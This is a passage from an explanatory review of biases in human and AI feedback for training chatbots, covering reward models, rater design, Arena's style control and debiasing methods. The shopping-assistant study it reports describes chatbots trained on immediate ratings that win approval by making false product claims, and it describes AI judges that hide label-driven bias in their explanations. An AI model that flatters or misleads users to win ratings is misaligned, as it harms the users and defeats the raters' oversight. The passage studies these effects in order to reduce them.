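Christian and colleagues (2026) also tested how much feedback can change the values a reward model inherits, such as Llama's leaning towards achievement and Gemma's towards relationships. They trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both.

During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third, and then stopped shrinking. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to close most of it. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers trained by a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

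Both starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, but Christian and colleagues found the same difference in versions without that training.

They also used the training formula in reverse. In the notation used earlier, training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(score/τ), apart from a constant. Rearranging this gives

score = τ × log(new probability / starting probability) + constant

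Any two models therefore imply a reward that would turn one into the other, even if nobody ever trained such a reward. Christian and colleagues calculated a version of it for Gemma and Llama, giving less weight to words that neither model was likely to use. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama scored "freedom" higher than "love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes.

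These experiments didn't involve threats, gossip or bad news, but they show that enough feedback can change an inherited preference.

### Do base models favour good news?

One experiment tested a base model for something closer to a negativity bias. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten language models to rate, from −50 to 50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. People usually give losses more weight than equal gains when making choices, but when they rate their feelings in this kind of task, the two are roughly equal in strength.

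Most of the models rated gains more strongly than losses. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest difference. It rated gains of £6 or more close to the maximum, and equal losses only about half as strongly. The same model, or a close version of it, turned anxious posts into hopeful ones.

Nine of the ten models had gone through further training after learning from text. The tenth, the base model Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same tendency. On average, it rated a £5 gain at about 41 and a £5 loss at about −32. Marks and Vollberg conclude that training on people's preferences is unlikely to be the only cause. They suggest that the models may have learned the difference from human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones.

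They describe the result as preliminary. It comes from one earlier dataset, whose prompts had missing spaces and didn't state the chance of winning. The provider withdrew the base model before they could repeat the test with better prompts. Only 62 per cent of the base model's simulated participants rated gains more strongly.

The effect also depended on the form of the question. When Marks and Vollberg gave two of the finished models all the gains and losses in a single prompt, the difference between gains and losses mostly disappeared, and for one model it reversed slightly in one of the two tasks. A model that looks positive when it judges one item at a time may therefore look neutral when it compares several.

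Acerbi and Stubbersfield use training text to explain a preference for negative content, while Marks and Vollberg use it to explain a stronger response to gains. Both could be right, because stories may contain many disasters even if everyday language contains many cheerful words. But if training text can explain a bias in either direction, researchers would have to test that explanation separately by measuring the text, predicting a particular bias from it, and checking whether models trained on different text differ as predicted.

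### An experiment to separate feedback from inheritance

Christian and colleagues kept the feedback the same and changed the base model. To measure the effect of biased raters, researchers would do the reverse and train copies of one base model on different feedback. Ideally, the base model's training text would predate ChatGPT, because newer web text may include chatbots' answers, which could pass on the effects of earlier raters before the model is trained on any feedback.

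To study threats, the researchers would first train every copy on the same example answers, then create three sets of comparisons with the same prompts and answers. Some pairs would contain two equally good answers, only one of which warns about an unlikely danger. The answer with the warning would win 50 per cent of these comparisons in the first set, 60 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. Every other choice would be the same in all three sets. In the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the three percentages correspond to a pull w of 0, about 0.4 and about −0.4.

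The researchers would train a reward model on each set, then use it to train a copy of the language model. They would keep the settings the same and repeat each run several times to distinguish the effect of the feedback from chance differences between runs.

The researchers would test the model at every stage of training, starting with the base model. A base model follows requests poorly, so they could measure the probability it assigns to each of two summaries of the same story, one that keeps a threat and one that keeps a different detail. The same measure would work on the later versions, and they could also run full transmission chains with those versions, using many new stories and several requests.

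Let A be the advantage of threats over other content, in percentage points. Because all the copies start from the same model, the effect of biased feedback is simply

A after biased feedback − A after unbiased feedback

If A is 10 points before the comparisons, 8 after unbiased feedback and 15 after feedback that favours warnings, then the biased choices added 7 points. The other 8 are the 10-point advantage the model started with, minus the 2 points that training on unbiased choices removed. A researcher who tested only the finished model would find a bias of 15 points and might wrongly attribute all of it to the raters.

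Artificial choices would show whether a bias of this size in feedback can change what a model passes on. Testing whether real raters cause such a change would take a second experiment. Researchers could measure how strongly many raters prefer warnings, then have those with strong and weak preferences judge the same answers as separate groups. The results would be harder to interpret, because people who like warnings may differ in other ways too. Repeating the experiment with guidelines that ask for warnings and guidelines that don't mention them would separate the raters' own preferences from the effect of their instructions.

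Training on comparisons of answers might also change a model's answers without changing its summaries. In that case, even a strong effect of raters on ordinary conversations would not appear in a transmission chain. The researchers should therefore also count how often each model adds unlikely dangers when it answers everyday questions.

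## Which ways of asking raters would reduce these biases?

Developers can try to collect less biased feedback before anyone knows how much of a chatbot's bias comes from raters. They can hide parts of an answer, ask raters a different question, hire different raters, or have them judge an answer only after its consequences are clear. Apparently nobody has tested whether any of these changes reduces the content biases known from transmission experiments, so the evidence for the changes comes from related problems.

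In the table, "tested on feedback" means researchers tried the change, or something close to it, on judgments of AI behaviour. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from other tasks, such as reviewing papers or retelling articles.

| Change | Bias it could reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names and sources | Prestige | Tested on feedback from AI judges, and elsewhere on people |
| Rewrite both answers in the same tone | Preference for confidence | Only proposed |
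| Also ask which answer is worse | Pull of threats and other striking content | Only proposed |
| Reword the question or train raters | Any bias that instructions can describe | Tested on feedback, in a simple game |
| Use separate raters for accuracy | Confidence, jargon, familiar wording | Tested on feedback, with mixed results |
| Check facts before choosing | Confidence, jargon | Tested elsewhere |
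| Hire domain experts | Prestige, reliance on shortcuts | Tested on feedback, but not in a controlled experiment |
| Judge after the consequences are known | Flattery, false confidence, needless warnings | Tested on feedback from an AI judge |

### Hiding names and evening out tone

Raters usually don't know which model wrote an answer, but they still see the famous names it mentions. A developer could replace a journal's name with "a journal article" and have raters check only whether the article supports the claim.

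The best evidence that hiding authors' names might help comes from peer review. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher. Rejection was recommended by 23 per cent of reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 48 per cent of those who saw neither name and 65 per cent of those who saw only Inoua's. Hiding the names therefore removed both the advantage of Smith's name and the disadvantage of Inoua's.

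The names also affected who was willing to review the paper. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5 per cent of researchers accepted an invitation that named Smith, compared with 28.5 per cent for one that named Inoua. The experimenters therefore compared the three versions only among people whose invitation had named no author. Experiments like this are rare, and *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that they often cover a single journal or conference and can reach incompatible conclusions.

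Hiding names may not be enough if the style of a text reveals its source. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI judges rank answers to 200 medical questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. The judges favoured their own answers in both cases, slightly more when the names were hidden. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements instead of finished prose. Without labels, the judges no longer favoured their own selections. When the researchers labelled a set as the judge's own, its score rose even if the label was false.

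To even out tone, a developer could have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style, show raters the rewritten versions, and record their choice as a preference between the originals. A confidently worded answer could then win only if its content was better. This might help raters catch mistakes that they overlook in assertive answers.

But tone can carry information. "This is probably safe" and "This is certainly safe" are different claims, and a rewrite that made them identical would hide which answer was right. The rewriting model would have to keep every statement of probability and remove only empty assurances. It could also add its own bias, as Gemini did when it made anxious messages more hopeful for human readers.

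Hiding a source has a similar drawback, because publication in a good medical journal is a reason to trust a medical claim. As a compromise, raters could choose without seeing the sources' names, then see the names and choose again. The developer could then check how often raters changed their choice and decide which choice to use for each subject.

### Asking a different question

A developer could ask half the raters which answer is better and the other half which is worse. This could help separate what raters like from what merely catches their attention.

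Suppose an alarming detail makes people more likely to pick an answer whichever question they hear. Let d be the answer's lead in the raters' opinion and v the extra pull of the detail. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds of picking the answer are

d + v when the question is "Which is better?"

−d + v when the question is "Which is worse?"

If 60 per cent of raters asked which answer is better pick the alarming one, and 55 per cent of those asked which is worse also pick it, the log-odds are about 0.41 and 0.20. Half their difference gives d = 0.10, and half their sum gives v = 0.30. A developer who asked only which answer was better would have estimated the alarming answer's lead at 0.41, about four times too high.

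Asking raters which answer is worse would not remove a real preference for answers that mention threats, because raters who like such an answer will also be less likely to call it worse. Careless reading could also distort the result. A rater who overlooks the word "worse" will pick the better answer, which looks the same as an effect of attention. Including pairs with one obviously wrong answer would show how often raters misread the question.

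Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could bring people's choices closer to a preference model, an assumption about how people turn what they value into choices. Participants learned the scoring of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

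One preference model assumes that people choose the path with more points. Another assumes that they choose the path with less regret, meaning the one whose moves lose less compared with the best possible moves. The two models can predict different choices when, for example, a vehicle picks up nearby coins while driving away from a much larger reward.

When the researchers displayed each path's points or regret, choices moved closer to the corresponding model. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked, although each group had only ten people. In a follow-up, people learned the method in one game and were tested in another. Those who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to calculate regret showed no significant change. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired.

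Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the points model, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift choices towards the regret model. With nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, no question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved choices towards a model the researchers had not intended.

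The results show that training and displays can change people's choices without changing what they value. But the researchers knew the correct score for every path, and no such score exists for most chatbot answers. Choices can also fit a preference model better without being less biased. In one case, people trained to count points made choices that fitted the points model but led to a worse learned reward. A developer who wrongly believed that every warning improved an answer could train raters to make the same mistake.

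Researchers can also ask raters to ignore a particular consideration. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 3 and were told to ignore safety concerns and any attempt to discourage harm. Under this rule, a warning should not raise a helpfulness score just by mentioning danger. But some users need the warning, so someone would have to judge the value of warnings separately. The rule also works only if raters can ignore safety when told to.

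### Separating accuracy from overall quality

A single overall rating lets style make up for mistakes. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' overall ratings with the errors that a separate group reported, and found that refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors had much less effect. A developer could collect both overall ratings and error reports, train a reward model on each, and decide how much accuracy should count.

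However, raters who look only for errors can still be influenced by their general impression of a response. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written to a different prompt. These were irrelevant to the request, but there was no reason to expect more factual errors in them. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors and contradictions in these responses, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers disliked the responses at first sight and then expected to find mistakes. They think precise instructions, several examples and better-trained raters would partly solve the problem.

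Asking raters to judge an answer in smaller parts may reduce these biases. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) asked people to assess an AI model's and a human's comments on ableist language. When people judged the comments sentence by sentence, they agreed with each set about 72 per cent of the time. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9 per cent chose the AI model's and 23.4 per cent chose the human's. The paper attributes this preference to style and structure.

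AI judges show a similar pattern. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false labels about which model had written a text shifted the judges' choices of the best text by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted their ratings of specific qualities by no more than 12 points. A developer could therefore show raters who judge accuracy one claim at a time, without the confident paragraph around it. These raters would miss answers that mislead by leaving something out, even if every claim in them is true.

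People also tend to agree more about content than about style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) asked the same people which of two texts responded better to a prompt and which came closer to a given writing style. They agreed with each other more on the first question, and their answers to it changed less when they repeated the task a month later. This is a reason to ask the two questions separately, although people can agree and all be wrong.

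Checking facts first could make raters less dependent on signs of quality. The rating page could list verified facts and require raters to mark each important claim as supported or unsupported before choosing an answer. This should help most against confidence and jargon, which can make false claims look true.

Giving raters a list of facts would do less to reduce a preference for bad news. In Jagiello and Hills's retelling experiment, people who could reread the original articles distorted fewer statements, but their messages were not significantly less negative. Similarly, a warning can be true but not worth including. Whoever writes the list also influences what raters consider important, so a list full of dangers could strengthen the bias it was supposed to reduce.

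Domain experts can check more of an answer themselves, which may be why the researchers in Hou and colleagues' study did not reward extra citations. But expertise doesn't remove prestige bias. The reviewers influenced by Smith's name were also experts, so experts should judge answers without seeing prestigious names where possible.

Experts are also not the right raters for every judgment. In the terms of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a cardiologist can provide better evidence about whether a treatment works but has no special authority to decide for the public how blunt or comforting a chatbot should be.

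### Judging after the consequences are known

Raters normally judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate what happens next and show the rater the outcome. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper may be happy with the advice until the television arrives. A rater who knows how the purchase turned out is less likely to reward the false claim.

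The simulation has to use facts about the product, not the chatbot's description of it. Otherwise the chatbot could improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating, just as it can raise a human rater's expectations.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shop assistants. In place of human raters, a larger language model played the shopper and chose between conversations. The researchers scored each shopper's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for a suitable one, with the highest score for the cheapest option that met the shopper's needs. When the larger model chose without seeing the outcome, training raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit below zero. Satisfaction and real benefit both rose when the model was shown the outcome.

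The researchers then had 200 people each use one of two finished chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios. People rated the chatbot after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
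| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost the same first ratings, although one gave much worse advice. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect serious harm to users. But shopping for a product with one required feature is an unusually easy case, because the product either has the feature or does not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail when consequences depend on a long chain of events.

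The method could counteract flattery and false confidence, which make an answer more appealing before its results are known. It might also show the harm an exaggerated warning can do, for example if a simulated patient avoids a useful medicine and gets worse.

Rare dangers are more difficult. If the chance of an infection is 1 in 100,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of 1,000 simulated gardeners gets ill. Raters might then judge the warning useless, even if it would prevent enough serious illness to be worth including. They would need to see average results over a very large number of simulations, and the simulated probabilities would need to be accurate.

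### Why consistent raters can still be biased

Developers often look for unreliable raters by checking whether they contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's harm scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that the person had rated. Filtering out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

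This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new labels were more accurate. Prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who gives them all the same score may look consistent without being careful. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. Panels of more consistent raters changed 17 labels compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels of less consistent raters changed 11. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

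For some biases, filtering could even make the problem worse. Suppose people see two equally good answers, one of which contains a warning, and see the same pair again a month later. If someone picks the warning with probability q each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

An unbiased rater who picks the warning half the time has a 50 per cent chance of giving the same answer when shown the same pair twice. That chance rises to 82 per cent for a rater who picks the warning 90 per cent of the time. A developer who removed raters with less than 70 per cent consistency on such pairs would therefore tend to lose the unbiased raters and keep the biased ones.

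Repeated questions are more useful when one answer is clearly better, because a careful rater should then choose it both times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They point out that repetition cannot detect raters who always take "helpful" to mean "informative".

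Survey researchers have methods for problems like this. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as part survey research and part content moderation, because raters' judgments both measure opinions and help determine what a chatbot may say. They argue that current practice falls short of survey standards, including defining whose opinions the raters represent and checking that a question measures what its designers intend. They also find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate these choices.

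Following survey practice, a developer could ask a small group what "helpful" means to them, then revise the question before paying thousands of people to answer it. Recruiting from a clearly defined population would also make it easier to notice preferences peculiar to one country or workplace. But even a representative survey would reproduce a bias that nearly everyone shares.

Raters' circumstances can also create a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing how long raters have been working, when they last took a break, and how many distressing prompts they have recently seen. They predict that raters exposed to more distressing material will increasingly prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. Their hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines.

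There is no direct evidence yet that seeing distressing prompts leads raters to favour comforting answers. This would be hard to establish from existing records, because raters who see more distressing prompts also judge different answers, which could explain a change in their choices. Giving raters the same set of comparisons at randomly chosen points in their shifts would largely solve this problem. If they favoured comforting answers more towards the end of a shift, shorter shifts or a change of task might help.

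Asking raters about their own biases is unlikely to replace a direct test. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that, in a dataset of conversations with language models, people's stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers but on average had almost no relationship with measured features of the text. A person may sincerely say that accuracy matters most and still choose the answer that sounds more confident.

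### An audit with matched pairs

A developer could measure a bias by mixing test pairs into raters' ordinary work. The two answers in each pair would differ in only one cue. An example would be the earlier compost answers, one of which included a warning about a lung infection and the other a remark about steam.

The developer could expect an even split only if the two sentences were also equally useful. The developer would need pairs on many different topics and would randomize the order of the answers in each pair.

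Suppose raters choose the answer with the warning 55 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this corresponds to a pull w of only 0.2. But if the starting model included the warning in 20 per cent of its answers, and the answers were otherwise equally good, training with a penalty τ of 0.5 would raise that share to about 27 per cent.

The number of comparisons needed to detect such a bias is approximately

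n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the rate without a bias and p₁ is the rate the audit should be able to detect. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The value 0.84 gives the audit 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real shift to p₁ four times out of five. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.55, n is about 780. Detecting a shift to 60 per cent would take about 190 comparisons, while detecting a shift to 53 per cent would take about 2,200.

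The formula assumes independent comparisons, but they will not be independent if each rater judges many pairs, because someone who likes one warning will probably like others. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per rater and ρ is the correlation between the same person's choices. The next table assumes ρ = 0.05.

| Pairs per rater | Comparisons needed | Raters needed |
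|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 10 | 1,130 | 113 |
| 20 | 1,520 | 76 |
| 50 | 2,690 | 54 |

If the correlation ρ were 0.1, an audit with 20 pairs per rater would need about 2,260 comparisons from 113 raters. The real correlation is unknown, but a developer could estimate it in a small pilot. Similarly, reusing the same few pairs with many raters would make the result depend too much on the wording of those pairs.

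An even split would not prove that raters had no bias. With 780 independent comparisons, a result of exactly 50 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 46.5 to 53.5 per cent. Opposite preferences among raters could also cancel out, so the developer should look at how much individual raters differ as well as the average.

Matched pairs might also exaggerate a cue's effect, because raters have nothing else to compare. To check this, the developer could take two ordinary answers to the same question and add the warning to one of them at random. If the warning raised an answer's chance of being chosen about as much as predicted from the matched pairs, the audit would be a reasonable guide to ordinary ratings.

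The same audit could show whether a new way of collecting feedback reduces a bias. The developer would randomly assign raters to the old or new method and compare their choices on the test pairs. Detecting a fall from 55 to 50 per cent would take about 1,560 independent comparisons with each method. The total of roughly 3,100 is four times as many as a single audit needs, because the developer has to estimate the rate under both methods.

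## Can biased feedback be corrected after it is collected?

A developer can still correct for a cue after raters have made their comparisons, when better questions and displays can no longer help. The developer can adjust for the cue when fitting the scores, give suspect comparisons less influence, or add training pairs that teach the reward model to ignore the cue. Each method has worked in some tests. But raters' choices alone don't show whether a cue misled them or helped the user, so every correction requires a judgment, from a source other than those choices, about how much the cue should count.

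### Subtracting the effect of style

The voting website Arena has corrected its rankings for style since August 2024, when its name was still Chatbot Arena. It gives each language model a single score by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Some models seemed to win with long, heavily formatted answers, so the organisation behind the site added style to the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, known as style control:

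log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here s is a model's strength, each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and γ is the weight of that feature in visitors' votes. The regression estimates all the strengths and weights together. The ranking then uses only the strengths, as if the two answers always had the same style.

For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers divided by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their weights comparable. Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights of 0.031 or less. If the rescaling puts length in standard deviations, a length difference of one standard deviation would give the longer answer about 56 per cent of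 votes between equally strong models. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) added emoji and tone to the factors adjusted for in its ranking. The weights for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones, far smaller than the weight for length. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

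Arena still uses style control, but the weights do not carry over to every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site returned its ranking of search systems to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added two terms for votes from ordinary chats, some of which Arena now turns into comparisons partway through. One corrects for a tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

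### When the correction removes real merit

The side of the screen an answer appears on doesn't change its value to a reader, so Arena can safely remove the whole effect of position. It is less clear whether to remove the advantage a model gets from following an answer by the same company's model. In 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the preceding winning answer also came from a Gemini model. They may have written better answers in those conversations. A ranking of models can reasonably ignore this advantage because it came from the context, but if the answers were better, a reward model that ignored it would undervalue them.

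Length has the same problem, as LMSYS acknowledges. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer, and it may also be better. If the regression doesn't measure that merit separately, it attributes it to length. A weight can also depend heavily on what else is in the regression. The weight for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out and 0.031 when it included length.

Answers that LMArena classed as "very negative" in tone beat "negative" ones in 65 per cent of votes, perhaps because some of the bluntest answers were correcting a mistake. In one of its "very negative" examples, someone asks when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the reply is that this never happened and the question is nonsense. Its "negative" example is a wrong answer to a riddle.

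Let u be the real value of a cue and w the extra weight raters give it. The regression can estimate only the sum, u + w. Without a correction, an answer with the cue scores too high by w, but removing the cue's whole contribution makes it score too low by u. If a warning is worth 0.3 to the user and raters give it an extra 0.2, the correction replaces an error of 0.2 with one of 0.3. When u and w are both positive, removing the cue's contribution helps only if w is larger than u.

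This correction is harder to make with a reward model. On Arena, the regression can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because strength stays the same from vote to vote while length varies. A reward model computes its score from the text, so the score can include the effect of the length or the warning. For any number a, the reward model could learn r + a·z instead of r while the separate weight on the cue fell from γ to γ − a, and every predicted choice would stay the same. The developer would have to force the score to be unrelated to the cue, but the score would then also leave out any real value the cue had.

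In July 2026, Arena also introduced an optional ranking that combines visitors' votes with fact-checks. AI search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim in an answer is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. The factual comparisons have a weight of 25 per cent, and the votes have the rest. Models' scores on the two measures were only weakly correlated. A developer could use such checks to test whether confident answers deserve their higher ratings. The checks, like a list of verified facts for raters, would help less with a preference for bad news.

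### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Another method keeps the original formula but varies β, the rationality parameter, from one comparison to the next. Horter and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger well-known reasoning errors. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about an outspoken former student activist and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first.

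The researchers paired the correct answer to each question with the answer that the bias favours. They then simulated the raters, letting the biased answer win three comparisons for every one that the correct answer won. The method has four steps:

1. An AI judge estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a bias.
2. A formula turns this estimate into a value of β for that comparison: β = logistic(k(θ − D)).
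3. The reward model learns from all the comparisons, each with its own β.
4. The language model trains on the resulting scores.

The threshold θ sets where the judge's suspicion starts to reduce a choice's influence, and k sets how abruptly that influence falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so a choice with D = 0.2 kept almost its full influence (β above 0.99), one with D = 0.4 got a β of 0.5, and one with D = 0.6 got a β of about 0.002.

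The judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. A developer who distrusts every answer to a tricky question loses the especially useful feedback from people who avoided the trap. In a smaller experiment with 21 test questions, adjusting β for the question alone produced 9.4 per cent correct answers, about the same as no adjustment, while adjusting it for the chosen answer produced 54.6 per cent.

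The main experiment used 2,900 test questions. Before any of this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better with three biased labels, since a fixed value weakens correct and biased labels equally. Only 25 per cent of the labels were correct, and accuracy fell far below that because training pushes a model towards whichever answer scores higher. The adjusted version did not do significantly worse than the untrained model on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthful answers. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, also improved, from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent.

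Suppose one pair of answers has three biased labels, each with a β of 0.1, and one correct label with a β of 0.9. When both answers have the same score, each label pushes the scores apart with a force of β/2. The biased labels push with a total force of 0.15 and the correct label with 0.45, so the correct answer ends up ahead, by about 1.7 points at the best fit. If all four labels had a β of 1, the correct answer would end up 1.1 points behind.

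If no rater had chosen the correct answer, a low β would only slow the learning of the wrong ranking. Correct labels on similar questions might still help, since a reward model applies what it learns from one question to others.

The method can also overcorrect when there is no single right answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, and 60 of 100 raters choose the one with a warning. Without correction, this bias would lead the reward model to score the answer with the warning about 0.4 points higher. If the judge gives those 60 choices a β of 0.1 and the other 40 a β of 0.9, the reward model will instead score the answer without the warning about 2.5 points higher.

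The gains depended heavily on how often the judge identified the biased answer. For the 21 kinds of bias where it did so more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds where it did so less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by one point or less. The average of 67.6 per cent therefore includes near-complete success on most biases and failure on a few.

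In the main experiment, the judge decided which of the two answers was more biased, so its verdicts were already a kind of preference data. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained on those verdicts alone. It is therefore unclear how much the simulated human labels added.

The biases in the experiment were errors such as the gambler's fallacy, not transmission biases. The researchers excluded stereotyping because they considered it a social bias. Real raters may also make less regular mistakes than a simulation that favours the biased answer exactly three times out of four.

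### Training on pairs that isolate the cue

A developer can also train a reward model to ignore a cue. The simplest way is to copy an answer, add the cue to the copy and label the pair a tie. In the Bradley–Terry model, a tie counts as half a win for each answer, so training pushes their scores together.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons between equally good answers, one with a warning and one without, and the answer with the warning won 60. If the reward model learns a single weight for warnings, that weight will be about 0.41. Adding 100 more such comparisons labelled as ties would reduce it to 0.20, and adding 300 would reduce it to 0.10. The developer has to supply these labels, because raters who like warnings would break the ties in favour of the warning.

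*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) creates ties in a different way. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them equal. Neither answer helps with the new question, so features such as bullet points should not raise either one's score. Nobody has to list the cues in advance. However, a reward model could learn to ignore warnings in irrelevant answers and still overvalue them in relevant ones.

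*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of why a reward model prefers certain answers and selects those that point to cues that seem unrelated to quality. It then adds such a cue to the rejected answer in a pair and trains the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. If the cue appears only in rejected answers, the reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that contain it, as may have happened with words for minority groups. Adding the cue to an equal number of chosen answers would reduce this risk.

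A language model that inserts a cue into an answer may also change other things. *DynaCF* (2026) avoids this by editing answers with fixed rules, and tests this method on reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Simple rules suit surface features such as formatting, but they could not easily replace a threat with an equally useful neutral detail.

The clearest results come from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which trained reward models further on pairs of responses targeting particular cues. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by about 7 percentage points, to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the version with the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. But these measures use human choices as the standard, so they show that training can remove a bias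 the reward model has added, not one that raters share.

It may be possible to correct a reward model's biases without retraining it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses 500 benchmark examples to find the model's internal units linked to five superficial features, then alters those units whenever the model scores an answer. No published study appears to have used either this method or matched pairs to address a bias toward threats or gossip.

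### Do AI judges have the same biases?

An AI judge can be more biased than the raters whose choices it is supposed to correct. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding that AI judges penalise expressions of doubt while people do not. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of how wordy answers were had a correlation of 0.87 with actual length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. AI judges may simply be better at noticing length, but they would then be poor substitutes for people's sense of what is too long.

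AI judges also respond to something like prestige. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer in each pair as written by a human and the other as written by a language model. Swapping the labels on creative writing changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 16 percentage points, and how often Gemini 2.5 Flash did by 22. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and answers attributed to an unknown source came last. The judges seldom mentioned the labels when explaining their verdicts on creative writing, so reading their explanations would not reveal the bias.

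A judge with access to evidence can still be swayed by a false assessment attributed to an expert. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether a program had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. It confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the program after seeing such an assessment. It gave the work a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the assessment.

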